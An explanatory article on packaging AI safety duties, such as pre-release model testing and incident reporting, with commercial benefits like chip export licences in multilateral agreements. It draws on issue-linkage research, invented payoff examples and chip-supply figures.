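# Bundling AI Safety Obligations with Commercial Benefits in Multilateral Agreements

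## What is a package of safety duties and commercial benefits?

International agreements on AI safety oblige governments and companies to test AI models, report accidents and allow outside checks. Meeting these duties takes time or money, or means giving up some secrecy, and some of the parties whose consent matters most may see little benefit in agreeing. A package ties the duties to a commercial benefit that those parties want.

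Suppose a state has a growing AI industry but too few AI chips, the specialised processors that developers need in large numbers to train and run advanced models. It signs an agreement with a state that controls the supply. Under its safety duties, its developers will let outside experts test their strongest models for dangerous capabilities before release (pre-release evaluation), and its regulator will tell the other government about serious failures or misuse (incident reporting). The commercial benefit it receives in return is export licences for chips, which the supplier will keep issuing as long as the testing and reporting continue. The state commits to testing and disclosure, but does not promise that the models are safe. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, points out that nobody yet knows how to design evaluations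 that are valid, reliable and comprehensive.

Political scientists and economists call such bargains issue linkage, which Poast (2013), in *Can Issue Linkage Improve Treaty Credibility?*, defines as "the combining of multiple issues into a single agreement". A package deal is an agreement whose terms the parties accept or refuse together, so that a gain on one can make up for a loss on another. The Uruguay Round, the trade negotiation that led to the World Trade Organization (WTO), produced a very large package deal, in which governments had to accept most of the agreements as a whole, including rules on intellectual property and investment (Conconi, 2018, *Linking Trade Policy to Non-Trade Issues*). The alternative, which economists call ringfencing, is to keep each subject in its own agreement. *The scope of international agreements* (Vaaßen, 2022), a master's dissertation that surveys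 the theory, notes that separate agreements are far more common than pooled ones, although most of the models favour pooling.

What a party will accept depends on its outside option, meaning what it gets if it signs nothing. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) describes three options for mid-sized economies. They can buy American or Chinese AI systems and risk the supplier restricting the service or worsening the terms. They can hold back from using those systems and fall behind. Or they can pool chips, researchers and data with each other and build models jointly, which the paper recommends. If joint development worked, these states would have a strong model of their own, so they would need less from a package and could ask for more in return for signing.

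The simplest way to get consent is a side payment, which is money or another transfer given in return for agreement. Conconi observes that governments rarely use cash for this, even though cash could in principle fill any gap between one party's loss and another's gain. That leaves benefits in kind, such as chips, tariff cuts or market access.

A benefit in kind can also be stopped, which allows conditionality, a rule that a party receives the benefit only while it meets a stated duty. The European Union, for example, can withdraw tariff preferences from a developing country that violates international conventions on forced labour, and it grants extra preferences to vulnerable developing countries that ratify conventions on human rights, labour and the environment and accept monitoring.

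Conditionality needs an excludable benefit, one that the giver can withhold from those who do not join or do not comply. Safety is mostly not excludable. If the United States and China keep a dangerous model from reaching the public, people in Brazil are safer too, whether or not Brazil has tested anything. A government in that position can free-ride by enjoying the protection without taking on the duty. An old idea for addressing this, which Conconi traces through the literature on trade and the environment, is to link a public good that everybody enjoys to a club good that only members get.

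Computing power looks like a good candidate for the club good. Scholefield and colleagues quote a description of it as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". In practice, smuggling undermines the exclusion, and a licence is worth less to a buyer who can get chips without one. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI chips, estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025 (the unit is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip). The median estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of China's total.

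### Three kinds of linkage

The economist Giovanni Maggi, in a 2016 handbook chapter that both Conconi and Vaaßen follow, divided linkage into negotiation, enforcement and participation linkage.

Negotiation linkage means that governments bargain over several subjects in the same talks. The United States might want Chinese developers to report incidents, and China might want easier access to American chips. In a single negotiation, each can concede on the subject it cares about less. But the linkage lasts only until the agreement is signed, so Chinese developers could stop reporting incidents in the second year while China continued to receive the chips.

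Enforcement linkage deals with that second year. It means that a breach in one area leads to punishment in another. For example, the supplier suspends chip licences because the buyer concealed an incident, even though the buyer has kept all its promises about the chips.

In participation linkage, members penalise outsiders, or exclude them from something valuable, to get them to join. Scholefield and colleagues describe an AI version that Robert Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023. An international organisation would certify states that meet agreed standards for AI. To be certified, a state would also have to restrict its trade in AI products with uncertified states. A government that did not care about the safety rules might still join to keep its export markets.

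An agreement can combine these kinds of linkage. The chip-licence example has negotiation and enforcement linkage but no participation linkage, because a third country that ignores the deal loses nothing it had before. Vaaßen notes that theorists typically study negotiation linkage with bargaining games, enforcement linkage with repeated games and participation linkage with models of how coalitions form. A result from one of these does not automatically apply to the others, so it helps to know which kind someone means when they claim that linkage works or fails.

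### Telling a package from a coincidence

Announcing a safety agreement and a commercial deal together is not enough to make them a package. For example, two leaders at a summit might sign a memorandum on AI testing in the morning and watch a chip company sign a supply contract in the afternoon, and the communiqué will list both.

The test of a package is whether the giver would withhold the benefit if the other side refused the duty or broke it. An arrangement can pass one part of this test and fail the other. Many clauses in trade agreements seem to fail on breach. Conconi reports a comparison by Horn, Mavroidis and Sapir of 14 EU and 14 US trade agreements. The EU agreements contained almost four times as many commitments on subjects outside the WTO's mandate, such as labour and environmental standards, but many of the EU's obligations were not legally enforceable. A government might well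 have to accept an unenforceable AI safety clause to sign an agreement, but it could then neglect the clause and keep its tariff cuts.

The exit clause can help show whether an agreement is a package. In a model by Van Long and colleagues (2022), which Vaaßen explains in detail, a pooled agreement differs from two ringfenced ones only because a country that leaves one half also loses the other. Without that rule, pooling has no effect. So if a state could withdraw from the testing terms on notice and keep its chip licences, it would have two agreements, even if they were presented as one.

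Two kinds of deal can be mistaken for such a package. In the first, the giver would have supplied the benefit anyway. A chip maker with stock to sell and a government keen on exports may attach a safety condition that neither would ever enforce, which makes the threat to withhold the chips empty. In the second, the benefit depends on something other than a safety duty. Many chip sales, for example, forbid the buyer to resell to a third country. That condition protects the seller's export controls, but it is unrelated to whether anyone tests a model or reports an incident, so it is not a safety duty in the sense used here.

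The test will not always give an answer, because negotiating records are often secret and nobody can observe the deal that would have followed a refusal. Vaaßen reports that Maggi himself warned that linkage is hard to identify in real agreements. If the agreement's text does not settle the matter, the remaining evidence is officials' statements and, better, any case in which a party refused or defaulted and the other side had to decide what to do.

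### Whose consent does an AI package need?

A necessary party is a state or firm whose refusal to take part would defeat the purpose of the agreement. Some important players are necessary only for certain kinds of package.

Almost any such agreement could work only with both the United States and China. Scholefield and colleagues say this of the treaty they recommend. For the United States, its share of computing power is nearly enough evidence by itself. Using customs records, Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 had ended up there, compared with about 10% in China, including chips made in China. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives China a smaller share by ownership, with Chinese companies holding just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and any capacity they rent abroad.

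China has an effective veto with only a tenth of the world's computing power, because it and the United States are far ahead of every other country in AI development. If China did not sign, its developers could release a powerful model that no signatory had tested. American developers could then cite that release as a reason not to delay their own for testing.

If an agreement offers chips as a benefit, it needs the states that control parts of the chip supply chain, because a supplier outside the agreement could undo the threat to cut someone off. Only a few states have this control. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), one Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip. The Dutch firm ASML has a monopoly on the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest chip patterns, and the think tank ORF Middle East notes that no lithography machine can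 function without photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical whose supply Japanese firms dominate. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, American companies hold 90% of the market for rapid thermal processing tools, which are used at several steps of chipmaking. South Korea is also one of these states, since Evertiq's *Global semiconductor supply chain remains concentrated, exposing bottlenecks* (2025) names it among six economies that together create the vast majority of the industry's value.

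China is one of the six, with 24% of wafer fabrication but only 6% of chip design. On present estimates, it will not soon be able to supply the states that others cut off. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the main Chinese maker of AI chips, to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

The European Union's influence comes from its market. Its AI Act bars the sale of non-compliant AI systems there, so a developer that wants European customers already has a reason to meet European rules. A package that offers market entry as its benefit therefore needs the EU. The case for including the EU is weaker if the package offers chips, and rests mostly on the Netherlands' dominance in lithography.

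The rest of the list are companies. Chip makers come first in the supply chain, and Stanford HAI reports that Nvidia's chips account for over 60% of the world's AI computing power. Cloud companies come next. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of that computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, and Google alone owned about a quarter of it.

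The developers of the strongest models are also necessary, because they make the models that the duty is about. They do not always own the chips they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates, with wide margins, of how much computing power five American developers were using in December 2025: about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at OpenAI, 1.6 million at Google DeepMind, 1.2 million at Anthropic, 1 million at Meta's AI laboratory and 0.6 million at SpaceXAI. Epoch AI reckons that most of the world's AI computing power probably went to other users.

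Who owns the chips also affects who can enforce a rule. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs, so a cloud company could refuse to serve them if they skipped an evaluation. Google supplies its own chips, so it would have to refuse service to its own laboratory.

### Why do companies matter in a bargain between states?

A government that promises pre-release evaluation depends on the developer to deliver it, because the developer holds the model. Outsiders can query a finished system as a customer would, but more thorough evaluations need access to its inner workings, which only the developer can provide, either willingly or under a legal order. Much of the testing so far has been voluntary. Scholefield and colleagues note that leading developers often report voluntarily to government AI safety institutes, and that the British and American institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and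 Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They also cite a concern that an institute may be able to run its most sensitive evaluations only on models developed in its own country. Other governments would then depend on results produced by the developer and its home country's institute.

Private companies also control most of the benefits. The US government can license the export of a chip, but Nvidia has to make it and choose to sell it, and a cloud company has to decide where to build the data centre. If the benefit is access to a model, the developer sets the terms unless a law overrides them.

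Firms also influence whether a legislature ratifies an agreement. Conconi summarises a study she co-wrote on corporate lobbying over American free trade agreements. In more than 99% of cases the lobbying firms were in favour, and they spent more when legislators seemed less likely to ratify. Those agreements promised the firms cheaper inputs and better access to foreign customers. There would be little reason to expect the same enthusiasm from an AI developer if a package made it pay for testing while a chip maker gained the new sales.

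## When does adding a benefit turn refusal into agreement?

A government that refuses a safety duty on its own may accept it together with a benefit, provided it wants the benefit more than it minds the duty. Whoever supplies the benefit must also want the duty more than it minds supplying the benefit. The economists Tollison and Willett applied this reasoning to diplomacy in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations* (1979). They observed that most of the well-known proposals to link issues seemed to come from governments trying to carry a dominant bargaining position, or a veto, from one subject into others. They added another motive, mutual interest, which they took from the economic theory of exchange. Two governments that rank subjects differently can both gain by swapping concessions, just as two people with different tastes can both gain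 by swapping goods.

Cash could also turn refusal into agreement, but it rarely does. *Issue linkage and international cooperation* (Poast, 2013) describes how, in May 1877, the British prime minister, Lord Beaconsfield, sought an alliance with Austria-Hungary against Russia by asking, "How much money do you want?" He did not get the alliance. A legislature that would let a rival buy AI chips might never vote to send it money.

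Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, studied what happens when negotiators add or drop a subject or a party. A new subject can create or widen a zone of possible agreement, the range of terms that every party prefers to no deal. But it can also shrink or destroy that zone, or give a powerful party a one-sided gain.

### The condition for agreement

A package can succeed only if every necessary party gets more from all the terms together than from its outside option. For a package of *n* terms, each necessary party *i* must find that

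*v*(*i*, 1) + *v*(*i*, 2) + … + *v*(*i*, *n*) > *o*(*i*)

Here *v*(*i*, 1) is the first term's value to party *i* compared with today, and it is negative if the term leaves the party worse off. The party's outside option, *o*(*i*), is measured on the same scale.

Each party compares its total only with its own alternative, so the parties need not share a scale. Gains that exceed losses overall are not enough to secure agreement. If three parties gain a great deal and the fourth loses slightly, the fourth will refuse unless the others can pass some of their gain to it. Some terms would be unacceptable at home whatever benefit was added.

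Adding up the terms also assumes that the value of one does not depend on the others, which may be wrong for AI. A supplier might object much less to exporting chips if the buyer's developers submit to testing, so the two terms together could be worth more to it than the sum of their separate values. They could also be worth less together if foreign testers learned enough from a developer to make the chips less of an advantage. Sebenius lists such unforeseen interrelationships among the complications of adding subjects.

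### An invented example with four parties

The following example and its numbers are invented. State A leads the world in AI development. State B is its rival, state C imports most of its AI technology, and firm F develops models and wants to sell them abroad. All four are necessary parties. Under the safety duty, developers test models before release and governments report serious incidents. Under the access term, A relaxes its limits on exports of chips and models. Without an agreement, each party's payoff stays at zero.

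| Party | Safety duty alone | Access term alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, leading developer state | +5 | −2 | +3 |
| B, rival state | −2 | +4 | +2 |
| C, importing state | −1 | +3 | +2 |
| F, firm | −2 | +3 | +1 |

A badly wants the safety duty, because a dangerous model released anywhere could harm it. The other three would refuse the duty on its own. B would have to give up some secrecy, C would have to build up a regulator, and F would have to pay for tests and wait for the results. A would refuse the access term on its own, since it would give up part of its lead for nothing. All four gain when the terms are combined, even though none has changed its mind about either term.

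If the points stood for money, the safety duty would add up to zero across the four parties, because A would gain 5 and the others would lose 5 in total. The whole joint gain of 8 points would come from the access term. The parties could reach the same totals with no safety duty if B paid A 2 points for access, C paid 1 and F paid 2. So in this example the duty works as a payment in kind to A. The table also leaves out everyone outside the negotiations. The tests might make people in other countries much safer or hardly safer at all, and the four parties would sign in either case.

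A could also use the more aggressive kind of linkage, a threat. Suppose B already buys chips from A, which is worth 3 points to B. If A threatens to stop selling them unless B accepts the safety duty, B's outside option falls from 0 to −3. B will then accept the duty without any new benefit, at −2, although this leaves it worse off than before the talks. An offer of new chips and a threat to cut off existing ones can both satisfy the condition for agreement, but the threat gives B more reason to look for another supplier.

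### How the package can fail

Suppose the negotiators, late in the talks, limit the access term to chips. F sells models, so its gain from access drops from +3 to 0 and its total becomes −2. F refuses, even if the other three still gain a combined 7 points. The total gain across all four is still positive, so the other three could easily miss the problem. If they notice it, they could win F back by paying for its tests or restoring its access to foreign customers, but they would have to agree on who pays.

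A benefit is also less persuasive if the party can get it elsewhere. Suppose another country offers C chips worth 3 points and asks for no testing. C's outside option rises from 0 to +3, so it would turn down a package worth +2. C is no more hostile to safety than before, and the package would still leave it better off than it is today. To get C's signature, A would have to improve its offer or persuade the other supplier to require the same testing.

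The parties can't observe each other's true losses, so each has a reason to exaggerate its own. B might claim that it loses 5 points from testing when it really loses 2. On the claimed figure the package is worth −1 to B, so A adds more chips, worth 2 points to B. This reduces A's gain by 2 points, to 1, and raises B's true gain to 4. If C then wins the same concession in the same way, A's total falls to −1 and A rejects the deal, even though the original terms would have benefited everyone. A could refuse to believe such claims, but then it might turn down a party whose losses really are that large.

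The offer itself may encourage the exaggeration. Poast cites the political scientist James Morrow's argument that the other side can read an offer of linkage as a sign of weakness. If A offers chips early, B may conclude that A is desperate for the safety duty and demand more in return. Parties can also exaggerate their willingness to agree. In *Roundtable XII-7* (Fuhrmann, Kim and colleagues, 2021), a discussion of Poast's later book on military alliances, Tongfi Kim points out that a government desperate for an ally may propose a war plan close to its partner's, even if it prefers a different one. An importing state desperate for chips could likewise express more enthusiasm for testing than it feels.

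Adding a benefit can also create an opponent who did not object to the safety duty. Suppose A cannot deliver the extra chips unless a fifth state, G, changes its export rules. G was indifferent to the duty, and nobody needed its consent. But the access term leaves it 1 point worse off, and it can now stop the package by refusing. The new opponent may also be inside one of the original parties. Legislators in A might ignore an agreement on model testing but fight hard against selling chips to a rival.

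Countries outside the agreement can also have reasons to object. Conconi describes a model by Nuno Limão in which a large country cuts tariffs for a small one in return for cooperation on matters such as labour standards. The large country then has an incentive to raise its tariffs on everyone else, because a wider gap makes membership more valuable and lets it ask for a bigger concession. A chip supplier could be similarly tempted to treat outsiders worse so that it can demand more safety from members, but this would also antagonise more governments.

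### The case for keeping subjects separate

Even a package that satisfies everyone on paper takes time and staff to negotiate. Carraro and Marchiori (2004), in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*, credit Tollison and Willett, and also Sebenius, with pointing out that linkage raises these transaction costs. The costs grow with the number of parties and subjects. Four parties form six pairs, each with its own differences to settle, and five parties form ten. Every added subject gives each pair something else to disagree about and may bring in another ministry with its own experts and priorities. In the invented example, F gains only 1 point, so legal fees and staff time worth 1 point would be enough to lose its consent.

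Conconi thinks such costs can explain why linkage is more common in regional trade agreements than in worldwide ones. She reports that more than a third of 279 preferential trade agreements in one dataset contain legally enforceable provisions on subjects outside the WTO's mandate. So the costs favour packages with few members, but they do not rule linkage out.

The order of the talks can matter too. Conconi describes work by Brian Copeland on countries that negotiate over trade and global pollution. A country whose export industries pollute heavily would like to settle free trade first, because that commits it to polluting more and strengthens its position when the talks turn to pollution. The countries that buy its exports would rather settle both together. A state that wants chips has a similar reason to ask for export licences before it discusses testing. Once it has the chips, its developers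 can build stronger models, and the supplier has more to fear from a refusal to test them.

Linkage can let governments trade concessions across subjects, but a stricter form forbids them to settle the subjects separately. Conconi and Perroni (2001), in *Issue Linkage and Issue Tie-in in Multilateral Negotiations*, call this a tie-in rule. They ask whether it makes a global agreement on both trade and pollution more stable. An agreement is stable if no country or group of countries can profit by breaking away once the others have responded. Their model has three identical countries and assumes that agreements bind whoever signs them, so it doesn't cover cheating after signature.

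The tie-in rule helps in one of the modelled cases, where imports make up a large share of consumption. If all three countries cooperate on everything, each gets a payoff of 0.722. Without the rule, one country can leave the pollution agreement, stay in the trade agreement and get 0.742. The other two fall to 0.697, but they accept this because any response would leave them even worse off. Under the rule, a country that leaves the pollution agreement must also leave the trade agreement. Its payoff would then be 0.642, so it stays in both.

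In another case, imports are a small share of consumption and the same tie-in rule breaks the agreement. Full cooperation gives each country 0.907. A country that leaves both agreements gets 0.923, because it loses little trade and still benefits from the other two countries' pollution cuts. Under the rule, those two must cooperate on both subjects, for 0.866 each, or on neither, for 0.863, so they keep cooperating and the country that left keeps its gain. Without the rule, they could credibly threaten to stop cooperating on pollution and keep their trade agreement, because that would give them 0.868 each. The country that left would then get 0.859, less than under full cooperation, so it would not leave in the first place.

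Conconi and Perroni tried 190 combinations of two of the model's parameters. The tie-in rule changed whether the agreement was stable in 37% of them. It stabilized the agreement in nine-tenths of those cases and destabilized it in the rest. These shares depend on the range of parameters they tried and are not a forecast for real negotiations. Some results also changed when they altered how countries divide the gains. With side payments, for instance, the tie-in rule no longer made a difference in the case where it had helped.

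They conclude that tie-in suits problems that are small compared with the value of trade, and is more likely to get in the way on a problem as large as climate change. AI could be either kind of problem. A state that imports nearly all its chips would lose a great deal by leaving a package, much like a country in the first case. A state that can make or smuggle enough chips would lose less, so its decision to stay might depend on whether the other members would keep testing without it. If they would stop, and the state would suffer as a result, it has a reason to stay even without a chip deal. A rule that made the other members end their own chip trade whenever they stopped testing would weaken that reason.

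### Trade offers in European alliance talks

Signed treaties alone cannot show whether linkage produces agreement, because they leave out the talks that failed even though someone offered a benefit. Poast (2012), in *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, therefore collected failed negotiations over military alliances from published diplomatic histories and combined them with an existing database of successful ones. In 1816, for example, Britain offered to help Spain suppress rebellions in its colonies if Spain opened those colonies to trade, but Spain refused.

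The full dataset covers 308 alliance negotiations between 1815 and 1945 that involved at least one European power. Of these, 181 ended in an alliance and 127 did not. Negotiators offered an economic benefit in only 20 of them, trade in 12 and aid in 8. Poast takes this rarity as a sign that linkage is burdensome. The parties must bargain over the offer, it may be unpopular at home, and officials must later make sure that their own country complies with it.

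Poast estimated the effect of a trade offer by matching each negotiation that included one with a similar negotiation that did not, then comparing how often the two groups reached agreement. For the earlier part of the period, he matched negotiations on factors including the size of the weakest participant's armed forces, the number of states involved, whether they shared borders and whether a major crisis was under way. He counted each negotiation as one case, however many states took part. The more usual method of splitting a group into pairs can mislead, because some pairs, such as Belgium and Turkey, are allies only because both belong to NATO.

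Poast's doctoral dissertation, *Issue Linkage and International Cooperation*, estimates that trade offers raised the chance of agreement by 36 percentage points between 1860 and 1945. The abstract of Poast's 2012 article says only that they raised it "substantially", but Poast's 2013 article gives 36 points as the 2012 article's result. The 2013 article also corrects the figure downward, because historians may have failed to record some offers made in talks that collapsed, which would make linkage look more successful than it was. After Poast allowed for such missing offers, under some assumptions about them, the largest possible effect was 23 points.

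That would still be a large effect for a single bargaining move, but the evidence is thin. The dataset contains a dozen trade offers, so a few different outcomes could change the estimate substantially. Matching also adjusts only for differences the researcher has measured. Poast mentions an argument by George Downs and colleagues that states add subjects to a treaty when they were likely to agree on the main one anyway. Governments that badly wanted an alliance might have been readier both to offer trade and to sign, and matching on army size would not correct for this.

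For 1815 to 1859, Poast estimated that a trade offer lowered the chance of agreement by 51 percentage points, though he warns that the sample is small and the result needs great caution. He had expected trade offers to do less in those years because European governments did not yet value free trade as they did after Britain and France signed the Cobden–Chevalier treaty in 1860. Richard Cobden, the British free-trade campaigner, recalled that foreigners had been so suspicious of England's motives that pressing free trade on them only helped opponents of free trade. If such attitudes explain the difference between the two periods, a supplier that thinks its chips or models are a generous offer should find out whether the other side agrees. A government that suspects a plan to keep it dependent may see access to them as a disadvantage.

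### How far do alliances resemble AI agreements?

Poast argues that alliances are a hard test for trade offers. Alliances concern a state's survival, so if a trade offer can settle a disagreement over one, it should also work for many less serious subjects. An AI agreement would share some features with an alliance. It would affect national security, a few powerful states could block it, and each would know more about its own intentions than the others did.

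Governments that open alliance talks usually want an alliance and disagree about its terms. In AI talks, some parties may not want the safety duty at all, so the benefit would have to be their whole reason for signing. Alliance partners also tend to share an enemy, while an AI agreement would need the consent of rivals such as the United States and China. Allies can refuse to defend a country that has not joined, but the safety that testing produces mostly cannot be withheld from countries outside the agreement. In this respect, the pollution model is closer to AI than the alliance data are. The alliance negotiators also did not need a private company to hand over its product for inspection.

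The age of the data is another difficulty. In *Roundtable XII-7*, Kim notes that alliances between strong and weak states have become more common since 1945, that nuclear weapons have changed what allies can do for each other, and that the end of colonial empires may have altered the connection between trade and alliances. He gives the 1951 security treaty between the United States and Japan as an example of an unequal bargain. The two governments negotiated it during the US-led occupation of Japan and linked it to the end of the occupation. Japan had its own military reasons to want the treaty but little room to refuse. An importing state with one possible source of chips could face a similar choice, and its signature would be weak evidence of whether it valued the safety duty.

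Poast's later book, *Arguing About Alliances* (2019), may be more useful to AI negotiators than the 36-point figure. As Fuhrmann and colleagues describe it, the book sorts negotiations by whether the participants had compatible war plans and attractive alternatives to an agreement. Those with compatible plans usually reached agreement, and attractive alternatives barely reduced their chances. Alternatives mattered when the plans conflicted. If AI talks follow the same pattern, governments that already agree on which models to test, and for what dangers, could sign even if some of them had another source of chips. Governments that disagree about testing would be far more likely to walk away.

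## How can a package avoid terms a government cannot defend at home?

The invented four-party example gives each government one score for the whole package, as if it were a single person. A real negotiator has to satisfy both the other governments and the people at home who can stop the deal. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, called this a two-level game. The negotiators bargain with each other to reach a tentative agreement at Level I, and each then takes it home for ratification at Level II.

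Putnam uses "ratification" for any decision at home, formal or informal, that an agreement needs to take effect. The US Senate's two-thirds vote on treaties is the obvious case. Labour unions can also refuse ratification by not cooperating with an austerity programme that their government has agreed with the International Monetary Fund. Ratification can also involve undemocratic bodies, such as Japan's military, which had a special role in ratifying the London Naval Treaty in 1930. A Chinese negotiator would probably need the support of security officials for a deal on AI testing, whatever the legislature thought.

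Putnam calls the set of agreements that would win enough support at home a government's win-set. Two governments can agree only if their win-sets overlap. Both sides must also accept the same text, because any amendment reopens the talks. A negotiator who misjudges the win-set may make a promise sincerely and then fail to get it approved, which Putnam calls involuntary defection. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, for example, American negotiators agreed to abolish a customs rule called the American Selling Price, but Congress did not ratify the change.

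A small win-set can help the negotiator who has it. During the Panama Canal talks, the US Secretary of State warned the Panamanians several times that at least 67 senators would have to accept the treaty. Such a warning can be both true and a bargaining move. State B in the example might exaggerate its security ministry's objections to foreign testers, just as it might exaggerate its other losses.

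Putnam's main example is the package deal that the leaders of the large Western economies and Japan made at Bonn in 1978. West Germany promised a fiscal stimulus worth 1% of its national product, Japan promised to aim for 7% growth, and the United States promised to free its domestic oil prices by the end of 1980. Putnam found that a minority in each government already wanted the policy foreigners were demanding but could not win the argument alone. The German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, privately favoured the stimulus while posing as reluctant. American negotiators occasionally invited other governments to press them harder on oil.

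Putnam infers that foreign pressure and domestic support were both necessary, though nobody can observe what would have happened without the summit. If he is right, someone negotiating an AI agreement should find out whether any officials in the other government already want models tested. An offer of chips could help those officials win an argument they were losing, but it would do much less if nobody there wanted testing.

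### When can compensation not help?

Some terms are burdensome but can be compensated for. If B has to hire testers and delay a few product launches, enough chips will make up for it. Other terms end a government's support whatever it receives in return. This can happen because the compensation goes to the wrong people. B's technology companies would get the chips, while the security ministry that could veto the deal would have to admit foreigners to laboratories that may also do military work. A term can also require something the government has publicly ruled out. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, who wrote that dialogue on the technology "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". An American negotiator could hardly win support at home for a treaty that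 gave an international agency power over American developers, however good its trade terms.

The four-party example shows how one such term can ruin a package. Suppose A insists that foreign inspectors test models on site, and nothing else changes. The safety duty is then worth 6 points to A instead of 5, but B's loss from it grows from 2 points to 12.

| Party | Safety duty with foreign inspection | Access term | Both together |
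|---|---|---|---|
| A, leading developer state | +6 | −2 | +4 |
| B, rival state | −12 | +4 | −8 |
| C, importing state | −1 | +3 | +2 |
| F, firm | −2 | +3 | +1 |
| Total | −9 | +8 | −1 |

A, C and F together gain 7 points and B loses 8, so no transfer among the four can fully compensate B without leaving another of them worse off.

If inspection lowered B's score by 10 points instead of 12, the package would total +1, and the others could in principle offer B enough to win its consent. But this assumes that compensation can overcome B's objection. If the security ministry would block foreign inspectors no matter how many chips B was offered, adding up points is misleading, and the negotiators have to change the term.

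They could have B's own testing companies do the work, once a body that both governments recognise has accredited them. B's loss then returns to 2 points and A's gain to 5, so A gives up one point of safety to get an agreement. This restores the original totals of +3, +2, +2 and +1.

That point represents a real loss of assurance. Foreign inspectors could watch the tests and report home without B's permission. Domestic testers depend on B's government for their licences and perhaps on B's developers for their income. Accreditation can show that a tester has competent staff and sound methods, but not whether a developer submitted a weaker model than the one it released or an official told the tester to leave out a result. If A trusted B's testers so little that it valued the duty at 2 points or less, A would no longer gain from the package and should refuse it.

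The trade agreement between the United States and Peru, which took effect in 2009, relied on domestic checks of this kind. Lee's *Organizing for Issue Linkage* describes how an American committee could ask Peru's government to audit particular timber shipments. Peru's forestry inspectors visited the logging sites. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a conservation group, compared their reports with export permits issued under CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species. It found that in a third of the cases, timber exported to the United States came from a site where the inspectors had found no legal logging. The inspectors had recorded the problem, but an outside group had to check their reports against the permits to show that the timber had reached American buyers. An AI agreement that relied on domestic testers would also benefit from a second record, such as a cloud company's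 logs of which model a developer was running.

### How can drafting make a term acceptable?

Replacing the inspectors changes who carries out the duty. Negotiators can also change how a duty looks at home, when it starts or who is told about it, but each change has a drawback.

A government can defend a duty more easily if its partners accept the same one. The agreement with Peru required both countries to enforce international labour standards and key environmental treaties, so Peru's leaders could present those duties as shared. But the side that asked for the duty must accept it too. If Washington wanted Chinese laboratories to admit outside testers, American laboratories would have to admit them as well, and American developers might lobby for a weaker duty to protect their secrets. The same duty can also burden countries unequally. A state with no advanced developers could promise to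 test every advanced model and have almost nothing to do.

Delegating a sensitive finding to a technical body lets a government act without seeming to bully its partner. When the US trade representative received a complaint about a collective agreement at a General Motors plant in Silao, Mexico, it asked the International Labour Organization (ILO) to take part as an observer. Lee argues that this let the United States present its enforcement as endorsed by a neutral third party.

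In return, governments lose some control over what the body publishes and who uses its findings. From 2011 onwards, ILO committees published seven reports and recommendations about a Mexican practice in which employers signed contracts with unions that the workers had not approved. American and Mexican unions cited ILO findings in a formal complaint against Mexico in 2018. The ILO had decades of experience with labour standards, whereas experts still disagree about how to test AI models. A new AI body would have to earn the trust that the ILO already had, and some American officials might see the body as the global governance they oppose.

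Governments can also issue separate national declarations, each worded in terms the issuing government can defend. The United States and China did this in September 2026, when they agreed to hold talks on AI and open a channel for incidents. The White House named the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, both sides had agreed to use President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", for AI in general. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, used "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" instead in its list of results, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

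China's foreign ministry avoided an argument over the new American name. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, a spokesperson said that China "respects the US side's wording", which does not commit China to using it. NDTV's *$30-Billion Tariff Cut, AI Dialogue*, a syndicated report, describes a slightly warmer response, in which Beijing valued the American term. Trump could tell Americans that President Xi seemed to like the new name, while Chinese officials kept talking about AI. Both governments described the purpose of the talks as an exchange of views on risks and benefits, so using different names probably harmed neither of them.

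Separate accounts of an agreement become a problem when they differ about a duty. In November 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told the broadcaster CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported Xi's more general statement that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included the agreement. If an autonomous weapon later caused a crisis, the two governments would have no common text to consult.

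Confidential reports would let a developer disclose a failure to regulators without giving competitors or the press the details. A government might also admit an incident privately that it would deny in public. But if the secret comes out, the government will still need domestic support. Putnam recalls that the American and Iranian governments both seemed to favour trading arms for hostages, but that their talks collapsed as soon as they became public. Secrecy also keeps out people who might notice a breach. Peru's government often rejected or delayed the Environmental Investigation Agency's requests for information, and the group could prove its case only because it obtained records from two other sources.

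Delayed entry into force helps when a duty is unpopular now but may be easier to accept later. After Bonn, President Carter's domestic advisers got the full removal of oil price controls postponed until after the 1980 election. The delay was risky for Germany and Japan, which had enacted their parts of the bargain more than six months before Carter acted on oil prices and nearly two years before his decision took full effect. Nothing in the agreement protected them if he changed his mind. Carter kept the promise, which Putnam attributes to the serious political and diplomatic harm that breaking it would have caused.

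An AI supplier that delivered chips immediately and waited two years for testing would take a similar risk. It could hold back the chips for those two years, but then the buyer's government would have nothing to show its critics at home.

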